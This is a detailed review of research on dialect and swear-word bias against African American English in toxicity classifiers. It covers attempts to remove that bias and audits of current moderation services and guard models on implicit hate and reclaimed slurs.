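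Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found a similar pattern with simpler classifiers based on words and short phrases. They trained one on each of five datasets and ran each on samples from 1.1 million tweets by users with mostly Black-aligned language and 14.5 million by users with mostly white-aligned language. The table shows the share of tweets that received each label.

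| Collection and label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Davidson, hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Founta, abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Founta, hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Waseem, sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Golbeck, harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

White-aligned tweets received only one label more often, "racism" in the Waseem and Hovy collection, at 0.3% against 0.1%. Feminist and anti-racism activists had labeled the Waseem collection, so expert annotators did not prevent the gap. A different mix of annotators did not prevent it in the Founta collection either. Almost half of the workers who labeled that collection were in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues question whether all of them knew English well enough for the task.

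### Is the penalty for dialect or for swearing?

Davidson and colleagues also compared tweets that contained the same word. The N-word with an "-a" ending appeared in about 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and "bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. The classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta collections gave a harmful label to almost every tweet containing either word, whichever group it came from.

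Dialect therefore barely affected whether these two classifiers flagged such a tweet, though it sometimes changed the label. The Founta classifier labeled 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets with "bitch" hateful, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned ones. With the other three collections, the gaps mostly shrank but did not always disappear.

The same figures show that these two words can explain only part of the racial gap in flagging. The Davidson classifier gave one of its two harmful labels to 22.2% of Black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned tweets, a gap of 13.8 percentage points. Even if it flagged every tweet with either word, and no tweet contained both, the words would account for only 3.3 points, or about a quarter of the gap. The rest must come from other features, which could include other swear words.

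In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of swearing more broadly. They trained versions of BERT on the Davidson and Founta collections and applied them to 50,000 tweets with an AAE score of at least 90%. They used a word-similarity model to replace swear words with milder words of similar meaning, such as "her ass" with "her butt". This produced about 6,000 reworded tweets. The table shows how the labels changed.

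| Classifier and label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson, hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta, abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta, hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% |

After rewording, the share of tweets given any harmful label fell from 98.6% to 66.0% with the Davidson classifier and from 95.7% to 56.5% with the Founta classifier. Swearing clearly had a large effect, but the reworded tweets still got harmful labels about twice as often as the full set of AAE tweets, at 29.4% with Davidson and 25.3% with Founta.

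Some of that remainder is probably swearing the method missed. In a check of 50 tweets, the replacement removed all the swear words and kept the meaning in only 78%. One reworded tweet still had "shit" inside a hashtag. Some of the substitutes were also fairly rude. "Brittany dry ass" became "Brittany dry butt", and both classifiers still flagged it, perhaps because it is an insult in either form.

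Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice*, repeated the swear-word experiment. They confirmed that removing swear words reduced the harmful labels, but the size of the reduction depended heavily on the substitutes they used. The original figures are therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

To study grammar, Harris and colleagues made lists of AAE words and phrases in four categories. The first covered auxiliary verbs, such as "we was" and "finna", which means "about to". The others covered habitual or long-past actions ("he be"), markers before a verb ("ain't"), and multiple negatives and similar constructions ("don't never"). The Davidson classifier labeled between 25% and 29% of the tweets in each category offensive, compared with 28.5% of all the AAE tweets. The Founta classifier's results also varied little between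 categories. The last category was the smallest, with only 138 tweets.

The experiment did not test whether AAE grammar has an effect, because every tweet in it was already likely to be AAE. It compared AAE tweets that matched a list with AAE tweets that might contain other features of the dialect. The lists also included "gonna" and "wanna", which many Americans write. A direct test would put the same sentence into AAE and standard grammar and compare the labels, which Harris and colleagues recommend as future work. They also had no white-aligned tweets for comparison, so they could not measure how much of the gap between dialects comes from swearing.

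The labels also suggest that swearing matters a great deal. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) combined the "hateful" and "abusive" labels in the Founta collection into one toxic label, which had a correlation of 0.67 with the presence of a swear word. The correlation was 0.26 for slurs and other potentially offensive terms for minority groups, and 0.04 for neutral terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". The collection's definition of abusive language included profanity, so annotators who labeled a profane tweet abusive may just have followed the definition.

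Swearing probably doesn't explain everything. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) ran their comparisons with and without sentences containing any of 363 swear words and found no statistical difference in the results. In one of their examples, nonstandard spelling came with higher scores. Perspective gave "I can't forget you" 0.04, and Detoxify, the open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, gave it 0.03. They gave "Cant fuhgit you" 0.24 and 0.76. Neither version contains a swear word, although "fuhgit" starts like one.

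Much of the dialect penalty is probably a penalty for swear words and slurs, which the classifiers treat as harmful in any dialect. Nonstandard spelling probably adds to it, but the evidence is too weak to show whether grammar does too. A penalty for swearing can still be a racial bias in practice, because it falls more heavily on communities that swear casually.

### Later measurements

Most of the early results came from Twitter, but Resende and colleagues tested six tools on four sets of text. Three of the tools score toxicity: Perspective and two versions of Detoxify, one of them designed to reduce bias. The other three, VADER, TextBlob and Flair, score how positive or negative a text is. The four sets were 500 tweets, the subtitles of 634 YouTube film reviews, 142 interviews with Black speakers and 39 interviews with white speakers in Ohio.

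The study used a dictionary of more than 1,800 entries to identify AAE. In the Twitter data, the toxicity tools gave much higher scores to sentences with at least one of these expressions. The highest-scoring fifth of sentences without such an expression scored at least 0.25 on Perspective, while the highest-scoring fifth with one scored at least about 0.55. The gaps were smaller in the film reviews and the interviews. VADER and TextBlob, which rely on hand-written rules and word lists, showed milder bias than the toxicity tools.

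The dictionary is a weak measure of dialect. The tweets in mainstream English averaged about one "AAE expression" each, and the interviews with white speakers in Ohio contained more per interview than those with Black speakers, so many of the entries must also be ordinary English. Sentences with these expressions score higher, but it is less clear that AAE is the reason. Resende and colleagues controlled the topic better than earlier studies by using single-speaker reviews of highly rated films.

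Ghimire tested toxic-bert, a freely available classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments, on 10,000 tweets with an AAE score above 80% and 10,000 with a white-aligned score above 80%. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the AAE tweets and 0.148 for the white-aligned tweets. Ghimire reports that the AAE tweets were rated 1.8 times as toxic, although the ratio is closer to 1.9. The ratio for the "identity hate" score was 8.8, but both averages were very low, at 0.046 and 0.005.

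The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05 for toxicity, so a minority of high-scoring tweets pulled the average up. Ghimire did not separate tweets with swear words from the rest, so the test cannot show whether swearing raised the scores. Ghimire also compared different tweets rather than the same message in two dialects, and assumed that all 20,000 were harmless. The developers of toxic-bert now recommend a newer model, which Ghimire did not test.

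Ghimire suggests that AAE is rare in the training data, so the classifier associates AAE's unusual features with other unusual features such as profanity. That is plausible for Wikipedia comments but does not fit the Davidson collection, in which AAE is over-represented. Sabadin and colleagues also observe that AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most training data. A classifier trained on plenty of AAE can still rate it as more harmful if most of the examples have harmful labels.

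### Could the methods exaggerate the gap?

Dialect estimation and hate speech detection both depend on word frequencies. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the dialect model may identify Black-aligned language by some of the same words their classifiers use to identify abuse. For example, the N-word with an "-a" ending could raise both a tweet's African American English (AAE) score and its hate score. The two scores would then correlate even if no other feature of the dialect mattered. Keeping only tweets with very high AAE scores could strengthen this effect, because those tweets have the most distinctive vocabulary.

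Sap and colleagues avoided this problem by using self-reported race. They ran their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by survey participants, of whom 374 were Black and 3,184 were white. The Davidson classifier's average probability for "offensive" was 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors, and the Founta classifier's average for "abusive" was 10.8% and 7.4%. Black authors' tweets were about 1.5 times as likely to get these labels, compared with about twice as likely for AAE tweets. Black authors write many tweets without AAE features, so a penalty on AAE would look smaller when averaged over all their tweets. The lower ratio therefore does not show that dialect estimates inflated the gap by that much.

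The Davidson collection contains tweets found by searching for hate terms, some of which AAE speakers used often and harmlessly. The correlation of 0.42 therefore describes tweets that match a word list, not AAE in general. The Waseem and Hovy collection is even less representative, because one user wrote 99% of its racist tweets and two users wrote 70% of its sexist ones. Topics can also link dialect to labels. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, found that certain topics in the Founta collection were both strongly associated with AAE and often labeled abusive.

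These reasons count against reading the label correlations as facts about how Black people write, but they don't justify dismissing the bias in the classifiers. The classifiers learned from skewed samples and applied what they learned to tweets that had not been selected with a list of hate terms. Removing a harmless post does the same harm to the person who wrote it whether the bias came from a keyword search or a prejudiced annotator. Researchers have since tried to remove the bias by changing the training data or the training method.

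It is harder to tell whether the two groups' tweets differ in how often they are harmful. Nobody had labeled the general tweets for harm, so Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. They said that testing this assumption would require a deep understanding of each community's norms. If "offensive" includes any swearing, and AAE speakers swear more on Twitter, then part of the gap is correct under that definition.

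Real differences in abuse are unlikely to explain the gap in the Founta results. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that at most 3% of tweets are abusive, but their Founta classifier called 28.9% of Black-aligned tweets and 14.1% of white-aligned tweets hateful or abusive. For that 14.8-point gap to be real, the two groups' rates would have to differ by almost five times the estimated maximum. It is much more likely that the classifier was wrong about most of the tweets it flagged in both groups, and wrong more often about Black-aligned ones. Measuring the difference properly would require tweets by Black speakers of AAE with reliable labels for harm, and Harris and colleagues knew of no such collection.

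## Attempts to remove dialect and swear-word bias from classifiers, 2020 to 2021

Soon after researchers first measured the bias against African American English (AAE), several teams tried to train it out of the classifiers. They used the same Davidson and Founta collections of labeled tweets and the same dialect model, and they judged success mainly by the false positive rate on AAE tweets. Some changed the classifier's internal workings, while others changed the choice of training examples or the labels.

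### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

A neural classifier first converts a tweet into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then predicts a label from it. If the representation contained no information about dialect, the prediction could not depend on dialect. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) tried to remove that information with adversarial training, in which two networks train against each other.

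Their model had three parts. An encoder produced the representation, a classifier used it to predict whether the tweet was abusive, and an adversary used it to predict whether the tweet was in AAE. The researchers first trained the encoder and the classifier in the usual way, so that the representation held everything useful for predicting the label, including signs of dialect. Then they alternated between two steps for ten rounds. In one step, they trained only the adversary to recognize dialect. In the other, they kept the adversary fixed and adjusted the encoder and the classifier to reduce this loss:

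loss = α × (error in predicting the toxicity label) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's output from 0.5)

The adversary estimates the probability that the tweet is in AAE, so an output of 0.5 is no better than a guess. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which weights hiding the dialect 19 times as heavily as predicting the label. Large values of α led to overfitting, and values near zero made the classifier much less accurate.

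They tested the result on held-out AAE tweets from each collection and on 20,000 general AAE tweets, which they assumed were harmless. The table shows the share of harmless AAE tweets that received each label.

| Training collection | Test tweets | Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | Same collection | Abusive | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | Same collection | Hateful | 3.2% | 2.6% |
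| Founta | General | Abusive | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Founta | General | Hateful | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Davidson | Same collection | Offensive | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson | Same collection | Hate speech | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Davidson | General | Offensive | 23.7% | 24.3% |
| Davidson | General | Hate speech | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Accuracy fell slightly, from 81.2% to 80.3% on the Founta collection and from 91.9% to 90.7% on the Davidson collection. On Founta, the method removed about a sixth of the false "abusive" labels. Xia and colleagues gave no false positive rate for other tweets, so their results do not show whether the gap between dialects narrowed or the classifier became less likely to flag tweets regardless of dialect.

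On the Davidson collection, the method made the results slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to the test set, in which annotators had labeled 97% of the AAE tweets toxic. That left 49 harmless ones, so the rise from 38.3% to 42.6% comes to about two tweets. But the rate also rose a little on the 20,000 general tweets, which a shortage of test examples cannot explain. The training data probably also had too few harmless AAE tweets for the classifier to learn from. In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025, first written in 2020), Iftimie and Zinn also found that success depended heavily on how researchers had built the training set.

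### How dialect survives adversarial training

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had already warned against relying on this method. They trained an encoder to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, using equal numbers of AAE and white-aligned tweets, so that guessing the dialect would be right 50% of the time. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49% during training, which suggested that the encoder had removed the dialect information. They then froze the encoder and trained a new network, with the same design as the adversary, on its output. The new network identified the dialect of 56% of the tweets, and of 59.7% of tweets that the encoder had not seen in training. When they trained an encoder to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user instead, the new network identified the dialect 63.1% of the time.

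A likely explanation is that the encoder and the adversary keep changing in response to each other. The encoder only has to hide the information from the current adversary, which it can do by rearranging the information instead of deleting it. A new network trained afterward can learn that arrangement because the encoder has stopped changing. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once. Each helped somewhat, but none removed all the information.

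Xia and colleagues ran into the same limit. Their adversary's accuracy fell by at most 10 points, and when they trained for longer, the classifier became much worse at detecting abuse. A classifier may not use the traces of dialect that remain, since a representation can contain information that has no effect on the label. But reducing an adversary to guessing does not prove that the classifier ignores them.

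### Training alongside a biased model

Zhou and colleagues skipped adversarial training because it had produced small gains for Xia and colleagues. They used RoBERTa-large, a strong language model at the time, and 86,000 tweets from the Founta collection, each labeled toxic or harmless.

"Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection" (2021) sorted words associated with toxicity into three lists: neutral terms for minority groups, potentially offensive terms for those groups (including reclaimed slurs), and swear words that don't refer to any group. Earlier studies had often used a single list of "bad" words, which hides the difference between a classifier that reacts to "Muslim" and one that reacts to "shit".

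One remedy came from Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, who had developed it for tasks such as answering questions about pictures, where a model can often guess the answer from the question alone. The researchers first train a simple model that sees only the shortcut, in this case a count of the swear words in a tweet. They then train the main model while combining the two predictions:

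combined prediction = softmax(log p + g × log b)

Here p is the main model's probability for each label, b is the biased model's, and softmax rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The weight g controls how much the biased model counts. After training, the researchers use only the main model.

For example, a tweet that contains swearing and is labeled toxic might get a 90% probability of being toxic from the biased model and 50% from the main model. If g is 1, the combined prediction is 90%, an error of 0.1. The error would be 0.5 without the biased model, so the main model's correction is one fifth as large, and it learns little from a tweet whose label swearing alone would predict. If the same tweet is labeled harmless, the combined prediction is off by 0.9, and the correction is almost twice as large as it would be without the biased model. The main model can reduce that error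 only by using something in the text other than the swearing.

The main model learns a separate g for each tweet because a fixed weight can overcorrect. Clark and colleagues planted an artificial clue in a task with three possible answers, then tested the models on data where the clue was random. An unbiased model would have given the answer suggested by the clue a probability of 33%. The main model gave it 22.5% with a fixed weight and 34.5% with a learned weight. An extra penalty in the loss discourages g from falling to zero, which would switch off the biased model.

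### Discarding the easy examples

Zhou and colleagues also tested two ways of filtering the training data that need no list of suspect words. AFLite repeatedly trains simple classifiers on parts of the data and discards the examples that most of these classifiers get right. DataMaps records how confident a model is in the correct label of each example during training, then sorts the examples into easy, ambiguous and hard. Both methods are based on the idea that shortcuts make examples easy to classify. The researchers kept a third of the training tweets, with the same proportion of toxic ones as before.

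*Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) describes a milder alternative, which keeps every example but gives less weight to those with phrases closely tied to one label. This lowered racial bias on the Davidson collection. Clark and colleagues point out that reweighting works only if the shortcut fails in at least some examples.

### Results for swearing

The table shows how often each version flagged harmless tweets containing swear words, along with its accuracy on all test tweets.

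| Training method | Harmless tweets with swearing flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.7% | 94.2% |
| With a biased model, swear words only | 43.7% | 89.7% |
| With a biased model, all three word lists | 44.6% | 90.4% |
| Random third of the data | 67.2% | 94.1% |
| AFLite | 68.0% | 93.9% |
| DataMaps, hard examples | 62.0% | 94.5% |
| DataMaps, easy examples | 60.3% | 94.0% |

Training with the biased model reduced the false positive rate by about a third, but the resulting classifier still flagged more than two in five harmless tweets with swearing. It also made almost 600 more mistakes than the standard model on the 12,893 test tweets. Accuracy returned to about 94% when the researchers put the biased model back at test time, so the drop in accuracy came from ignoring swear words rather than from poor training. Some of the extra mistakes may not be real ones, because the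 dataset counts profanity as abusive even when a swear word is friendly.

The filters barely helped. AFLite weakened the correlation between swearing and the toxic label in the training data from 0.67 to 0.60, but the resulting model flagged slightly more harmless tweets with swearing. Training on the easy examples, where the correlation was stronger (0.77), produced a model that flagged fewer. Weakening a correlation in the training data evidently does not guarantee that a model will rely on it less.

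The methods' effects also varied by type of word. Training on the hard examples cut the false positive rate for neutral group terms from 10.2% to 6.3%, while training with the biased models raised it slightly. For slurs and similar terms, the rate was 85.7% with standard training and 71.4% with all three lists. These figures equal 6/7 and 5/7, which suggests that the test set contained very few harmless tweets with such terms.

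Finally, Zhou and colleagues tested the classifiers on 3,000 sentences, including 300 toxic ones with hardly any swearing, such as "Cheese is made by french people who smell". The models trained with a biased partner did better than the standard model, and those trained on filtered data did not, but all of them did poorly. Making the classifiers less sensitive to swear words did not make them good at recognizing insults that contain no swearing.

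### Correcting the labels

For dialect, the biased model used the four scores from Blodgett and colleagues' tool instead of a word count. This lowered the false positive rate on AAE tweets from 16.8% to 16.1%, a reduction of about a twentieth, compared with a third for swearing. Dialect scores may predict the labels too poorly for the method to work. Zhou and colleagues had found this problem with neutral group terms, which alone predicted the label correctly 63% of the time, no better than calling every tweet harmless.

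They then changed the labels instead of the training method. They gave the language model GPT-3 four examples of AAE sentences with white-aligned translations and had it translate the AAE tweets in the training data. If annotators had labeled a tweet toxic but a classifier judged its translation harmless, the researchers changed the label to harmless. They reasoned that a message should get the same label in both dialects. They changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand and on average agreed with 84%.

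The table compares the results. Its last two columns give the share of tweets flagged in a random sample of 12,000 written by users who had reported their race. These tweets had no toxicity labels.

| Training method | False positives, AAE | F1 | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.8% | 92.3 | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| With a biased model, dialect | 16.1% | 92.3 | 12.6% | 7.5% |
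| AFLite | 16.8% | 91.9 | 11.6% | 7.3% |
| DataMaps, hard examples | 13.7% | 92.6 | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 91.6 | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Changing about 1% of the labels in the collection reduced false positives on AAE by a quarter. This was only one point better than training on the hard examples, which also gave a higher F1. The two methods differed more on tweets by authors whose race was known. The standard model was 1.74 times as likely to flag Black authors' tweets as white authors'. Training on the hard examples raised the ratio to 1.84, because flags on white authors' tweets fell by a larger proportion, while training on the corrected labels lowered it to 1.53.

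### Objections to relabeling by translation

The procedure treats white-aligned English as the standard of harmlessness. An AAE tweet counts as harmless only if a classifier trained on the same flawed annotations labels its translation harmless. Nobody checked whether annotators had also been too lenient with white-aligned tweets, although the earlier classifiers had missed far more harmful tweets in that dialect.

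Zhou and colleagues' examples suggest that the translation often worked by removing a swear word or slur. "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" became "Retweet if you like this!", and the label changed to harmless. "Oh fucking hell take a day off man" still contained "fuck" after translation and kept its toxic label, though it is no more hostile than the first tweet. The method therefore corrects the labels of some AAE tweets, but which ones it corrects still depends on swearing.

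Garg and colleagues object that all of these remedies assume the same words are equally toxic whoever writes them. A term may be acceptable from a Black speaker and offensive from someone else, and trolls imitate AAE to mock the people who speak it. Each remedy aimed at dialect also depends on a dialect model that may itself rely on slurs and swear words. Garg and colleagues cite a data set that took authors' race from their Twitter profiles, in which the N-word ending in "-a" was more closely associated with white authors.

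Zhou and colleagues presented the relabeling as a proof of concept and warned against using it in practice. GPT-3's training data probably included few varieties of AAE, and the model could add toxic language to its translations. They recommended translations written by people, and annotators who speak AAE or know it well.

### A second opinion from an AAE classifier

*Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) used dialect openly instead of hiding it. If a general classifier flagged a tweet and the dialect model gave it an African American English (AAE) score of at least 60%, a specialized classifier made the final decision. The researchers had trained the specialized classifier on unlabeled AAE tweets, then on labeled ones.

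On the Founta collection, false positives for AAE fell from 22.9% to 18.3%, with no change in accuracy (94.3%). However, the test set contained only 117 AAE tweets, and annotators had labeled 17 of them (14.5%) harmless. The improvement therefore amounts to less than one tweet per run, averaged over ten runs. Halevy and colleagues criticized earlier work for relying on the false positive rate for this reason. They also compared how often the system flagged tweets in each dialect, which does not depend on the labels. It still flagged AAE tweets 3.2 times as often as the rest.

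Their most useful result may be a review of 17 AAE tweets that the system had apparently misclassified in one run. They judged that the annotators had mislabeled six of the tweets, five of them as toxic. A system that overcomes the annotators' bias can therefore look less accurate than it is.

### Why labels may matter more than training methods

Suppose annotators called 30 of 100 harmless tweets in African American English (AAE) toxic, but only 10 of 100 harmless white-aligned tweets. A model fits these labels best if it gives the AAE tweets an average score of 0.3 and the others 0.1. A model with no access to dialect would have to give both groups an average of 0.2, which fits less well. Training therefore favors any feature that separates the groups, including spellings or topics that a word list or an adversary has missed. Once someone corrects the labels so that both groups have 10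 errors, knowing the dialect no longer improves the fit.

This explains how a small change to the labels could achieve more than an elaborate change to the training. But Xia and colleagues note that a classifier can learn a false link between AAE and abuse even from perfect annotations, which could happen if a keyword search had skewed the sample.

Good labels also take a lot of work. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023), which continued the work on biased labels, describes one careful way to label hate speech. Annotators rate each post on eight aspects, such as whether it humiliates people or incites violence, and the researchers remove inconsistent raters. This limits bias but requires eight labels per post instead of one.

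### What became of these ideas

Training with a biased model gave poor results when Garg and colleagues repeated Zhou and colleagues' experiments on three collections. It brought no improvement on the two smaller collections, and on one of them, false positives for AAE rose from 0.9% to 30.8%. On the Founta collection, false positives for AAE fell from 11.5% to 7.5%, but training on a random third of the data reduced them more, to 5.8%.

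Researchers still work on removing attributes from representations, now usually called concept erasure. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that earlier methods, including adversarial ones, still let a suitable classifier recover part of the attribute. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) propose another method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. Both papers report better results on tasks such as hiding a person's gender while predicting their profession from a biography. Simai and colleagues also prove that complete removal is possible under certain conditions, one of which is that the attribute is independent of everything worth keeping. When it is not independent, removing all of it also damages what is worth keeping. Dialect and abuse are not independent in the Davidson collection, where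 nearly every AAE tweet has a toxic label.

Researchers also still compare the same message in two dialects, mainly as a test. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used paired texts, some machine-translated and some human-written, to examine reward models, which score a chatbot's possible replies during training. These models matched human preferences about 4 percentage points less often on AAE texts and often scored AAE below white-aligned English.

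*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reverses the aim of the earlier work by strengthening the dialect signal that Xia and colleagues had tried to erase. The six language models it tested tended to prefer continuations in standard English when given a passage in AAE. The remedy adjusts a model's internal activity along a direction associated with dialect while the model runs, and needs no retraining. It improved the match with the user's dialect about twice as much as the best alternative.

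## Reclaimed slurs and politely worded hate in current moderation systems

Many current moderation systems start from a large language model, which has been trained on far more text than the classifiers trained on tweets and comments. Such a model could use the rest of a sentence to work out what a slur or a compliment means there. Reclaimed slurs and implicit hate test whether it does. A system that judges by surface form will flag reclaimed slurs, even though they aren't attacks, and miss implicit hate, which attacks a group without slurs, swearing or direct insults.

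Three audits have tested current moderation systems. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial services. Chance and Chang (*Policy Over Purpose*, 2026) tested eight systems on reclaimed slurs, and Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages.

### Hate without slurs

One example of implicit hate in the commercial audit is a statement that people's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. Its meaning is clear even though it contains no offensive word and names no race.

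Hartmann and colleagues tested moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Perspective, between March and August 2024. They used four collections of English text, each about half hateful and half harmless. The table covers three of them. HateXplain consists of short posts, and its hate is mostly explicit. SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, and ToxiGen is partly machine-generated. Each cell shows the share of harmless texts the service flagged, then the share of hateful texts it missed.

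| Service | HateXplain (explicit) | SBIC (implicit) | ToxiGen (implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

Every service missed more hate in the two implicit collections than in HateXplain, and flagged fewer harmless texts. The 33.2% miss rate given for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. Half of the ToxiGen texts were hateful, so the 70.3% accuracy that the audit reports for OpenAI implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful texts.

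Some of the misses come from the threshold. Perspective missed three quarters of the hate in ToxiGen despite an AUC of 0.83, so many hateful texts evidently scored above most harmless ones but still fell below the threshold. A site could catch more of them by lowering the threshold, though it would also flag more harmless texts. Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective's documentation gave guidance on choosing a threshold, while most of the other services left the choice to their customers.

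The researchers also estimated how much each word contributed to the wrong verdicts by masking words and recording how the score changed. In hateful texts that the services missed, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores. This fits the idea that pleasant wording hides hate, but the researchers analyzed only errors. Any hateful text with a low score must contain something that kept the score low, so the analysis cannot show how often pleasant words cause a service to miss hate.

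Two of the researchers then sorted a sample of 1,086 misses by hand. Depending on the service, they attributed 19% to 28% of the misses to implicit hate and 4% to 9% to positive wording. In another 8% to 15%, the writer had referred to the group by an unfamiliar name. The researchers disagreed with the "hateful" label in 7% to 12% of cases, so the services' true miss rates may be somewhat lower than those in the table.

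Newer guard models catch much more implicit hate, at least in English. Sabadin and colleagues tested three guard models from 2025 on the implicit statements in HateCheck. The small version of Qwen3Guard missed 15.0% of them, the larger version missed 8.6%, and PolyGuard missed 0.7%. However, PolyGuard also flagged 60.7% of the harmless sentences that resemble hate, compared with 26.2% for the larger Qwen3Guard. PolyGuard's miss rate is therefore low partly because it readily flags anything on the subject.

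### Group names and counter-speech

The harmless texts that the commercial services flagged often named groups. Google's service, a fine-tuned version of the large language model PaLM 2, flagged the largest share of harmless texts in all four collections. ToxiGen had 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

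The next table shows how well each service ranked hateful ToxiGen texts above harmless ones, by the group the texts were about. The scores are AUCs, so 0.50 is chance. To make groups comparable, the researchers mixed the texts about each group with an equal number drawn from the whole collection.

| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
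| Asian people | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Black people | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Latino people | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Muslims | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Jewish people | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| LGBTQ people | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Disabled people | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

OpenAI's service treated the groups most evenly. Microsoft's service ranked texts about LGBTQ people no better than chance, and Google's did worse than chance on texts about disabled people. Some of these results come from small samples, such as the 202 texts about women.

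Hartmann and colleagues also changed one word at a time, because some groups' texts could be harder to judge than others. In about 35,000 sentences, they replaced a minority group's name with a majority group's, such as "gay" with "straight" or "Muslim" with "Christian". On average, sentences scored 0.24 higher with "gay" than with "straight", on a scale from 0 to 1. But terms for Latino people usually got lower scores than the corresponding terms for white people.

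This test is the audit's best evidence that the services react to surface form, because the rest of the sentence stays the same. The likely cause is the one Dixon and colleagues found in Wikipedia comments. Of the HateXplain sentences containing one of these minority terms, 85% were hateful.

Group names also appear in counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate, often by quoting it. Hartmann and colleagues sorted 928 wrongful flags by hand and found that counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of them and reclaimed words 0% to 10%. These shares do not measure how often a service flags counter-speech or reclaimed slurs, because they also depend on how many such texts the collections contain.

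Sabadin and colleagues found that the small Qwen3Guard model flagged about 65% of counter-speech and 52% of reclaimed slurs in their tests. A platform that bans every quotation of a slur might accept the flags on counter-speech, but they would silence users on a platform that wants them to answer hate.

### Reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang used 300 posts that the *IYKYK* researchers had collected, 100 for each of three slurs: the N-word, "bitch", and an anti-gay slur that begins with F. They tested four moderation systems and, for comparison, four general-purpose models from the same families:

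| Moderation system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Omni-Moderation | GPT-4o |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 |
| Google's ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 |
| The Allen Institute's WildGuard | WildLlama |

Chance and Chang also used Perspective, which Jigsaw is about to close, as a baseline. The annotators belonged to the communities that had reclaimed the slurs. For each post, they assumed that the author was also a member and decided whether the slur was reclaimed. By majority vote, they labeled the slur as reclaimed in about 59% of the posts, and Chance and Chang counted the rest as derogatory.

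They measured agreement between each system and the majority with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa subtracts chance agreement because raw agreement can be high even when a system can't distinguish reclaimed slurs from other uses. A system that called every post reclaimed would agree with the majority 59% of the time, but its kappa would be 0 because chance would produce the same agreement. The systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs and were highest for "bitch". For the N-word, almost every kappa was negative, and the highest was 0.04, for Llama 3.1.

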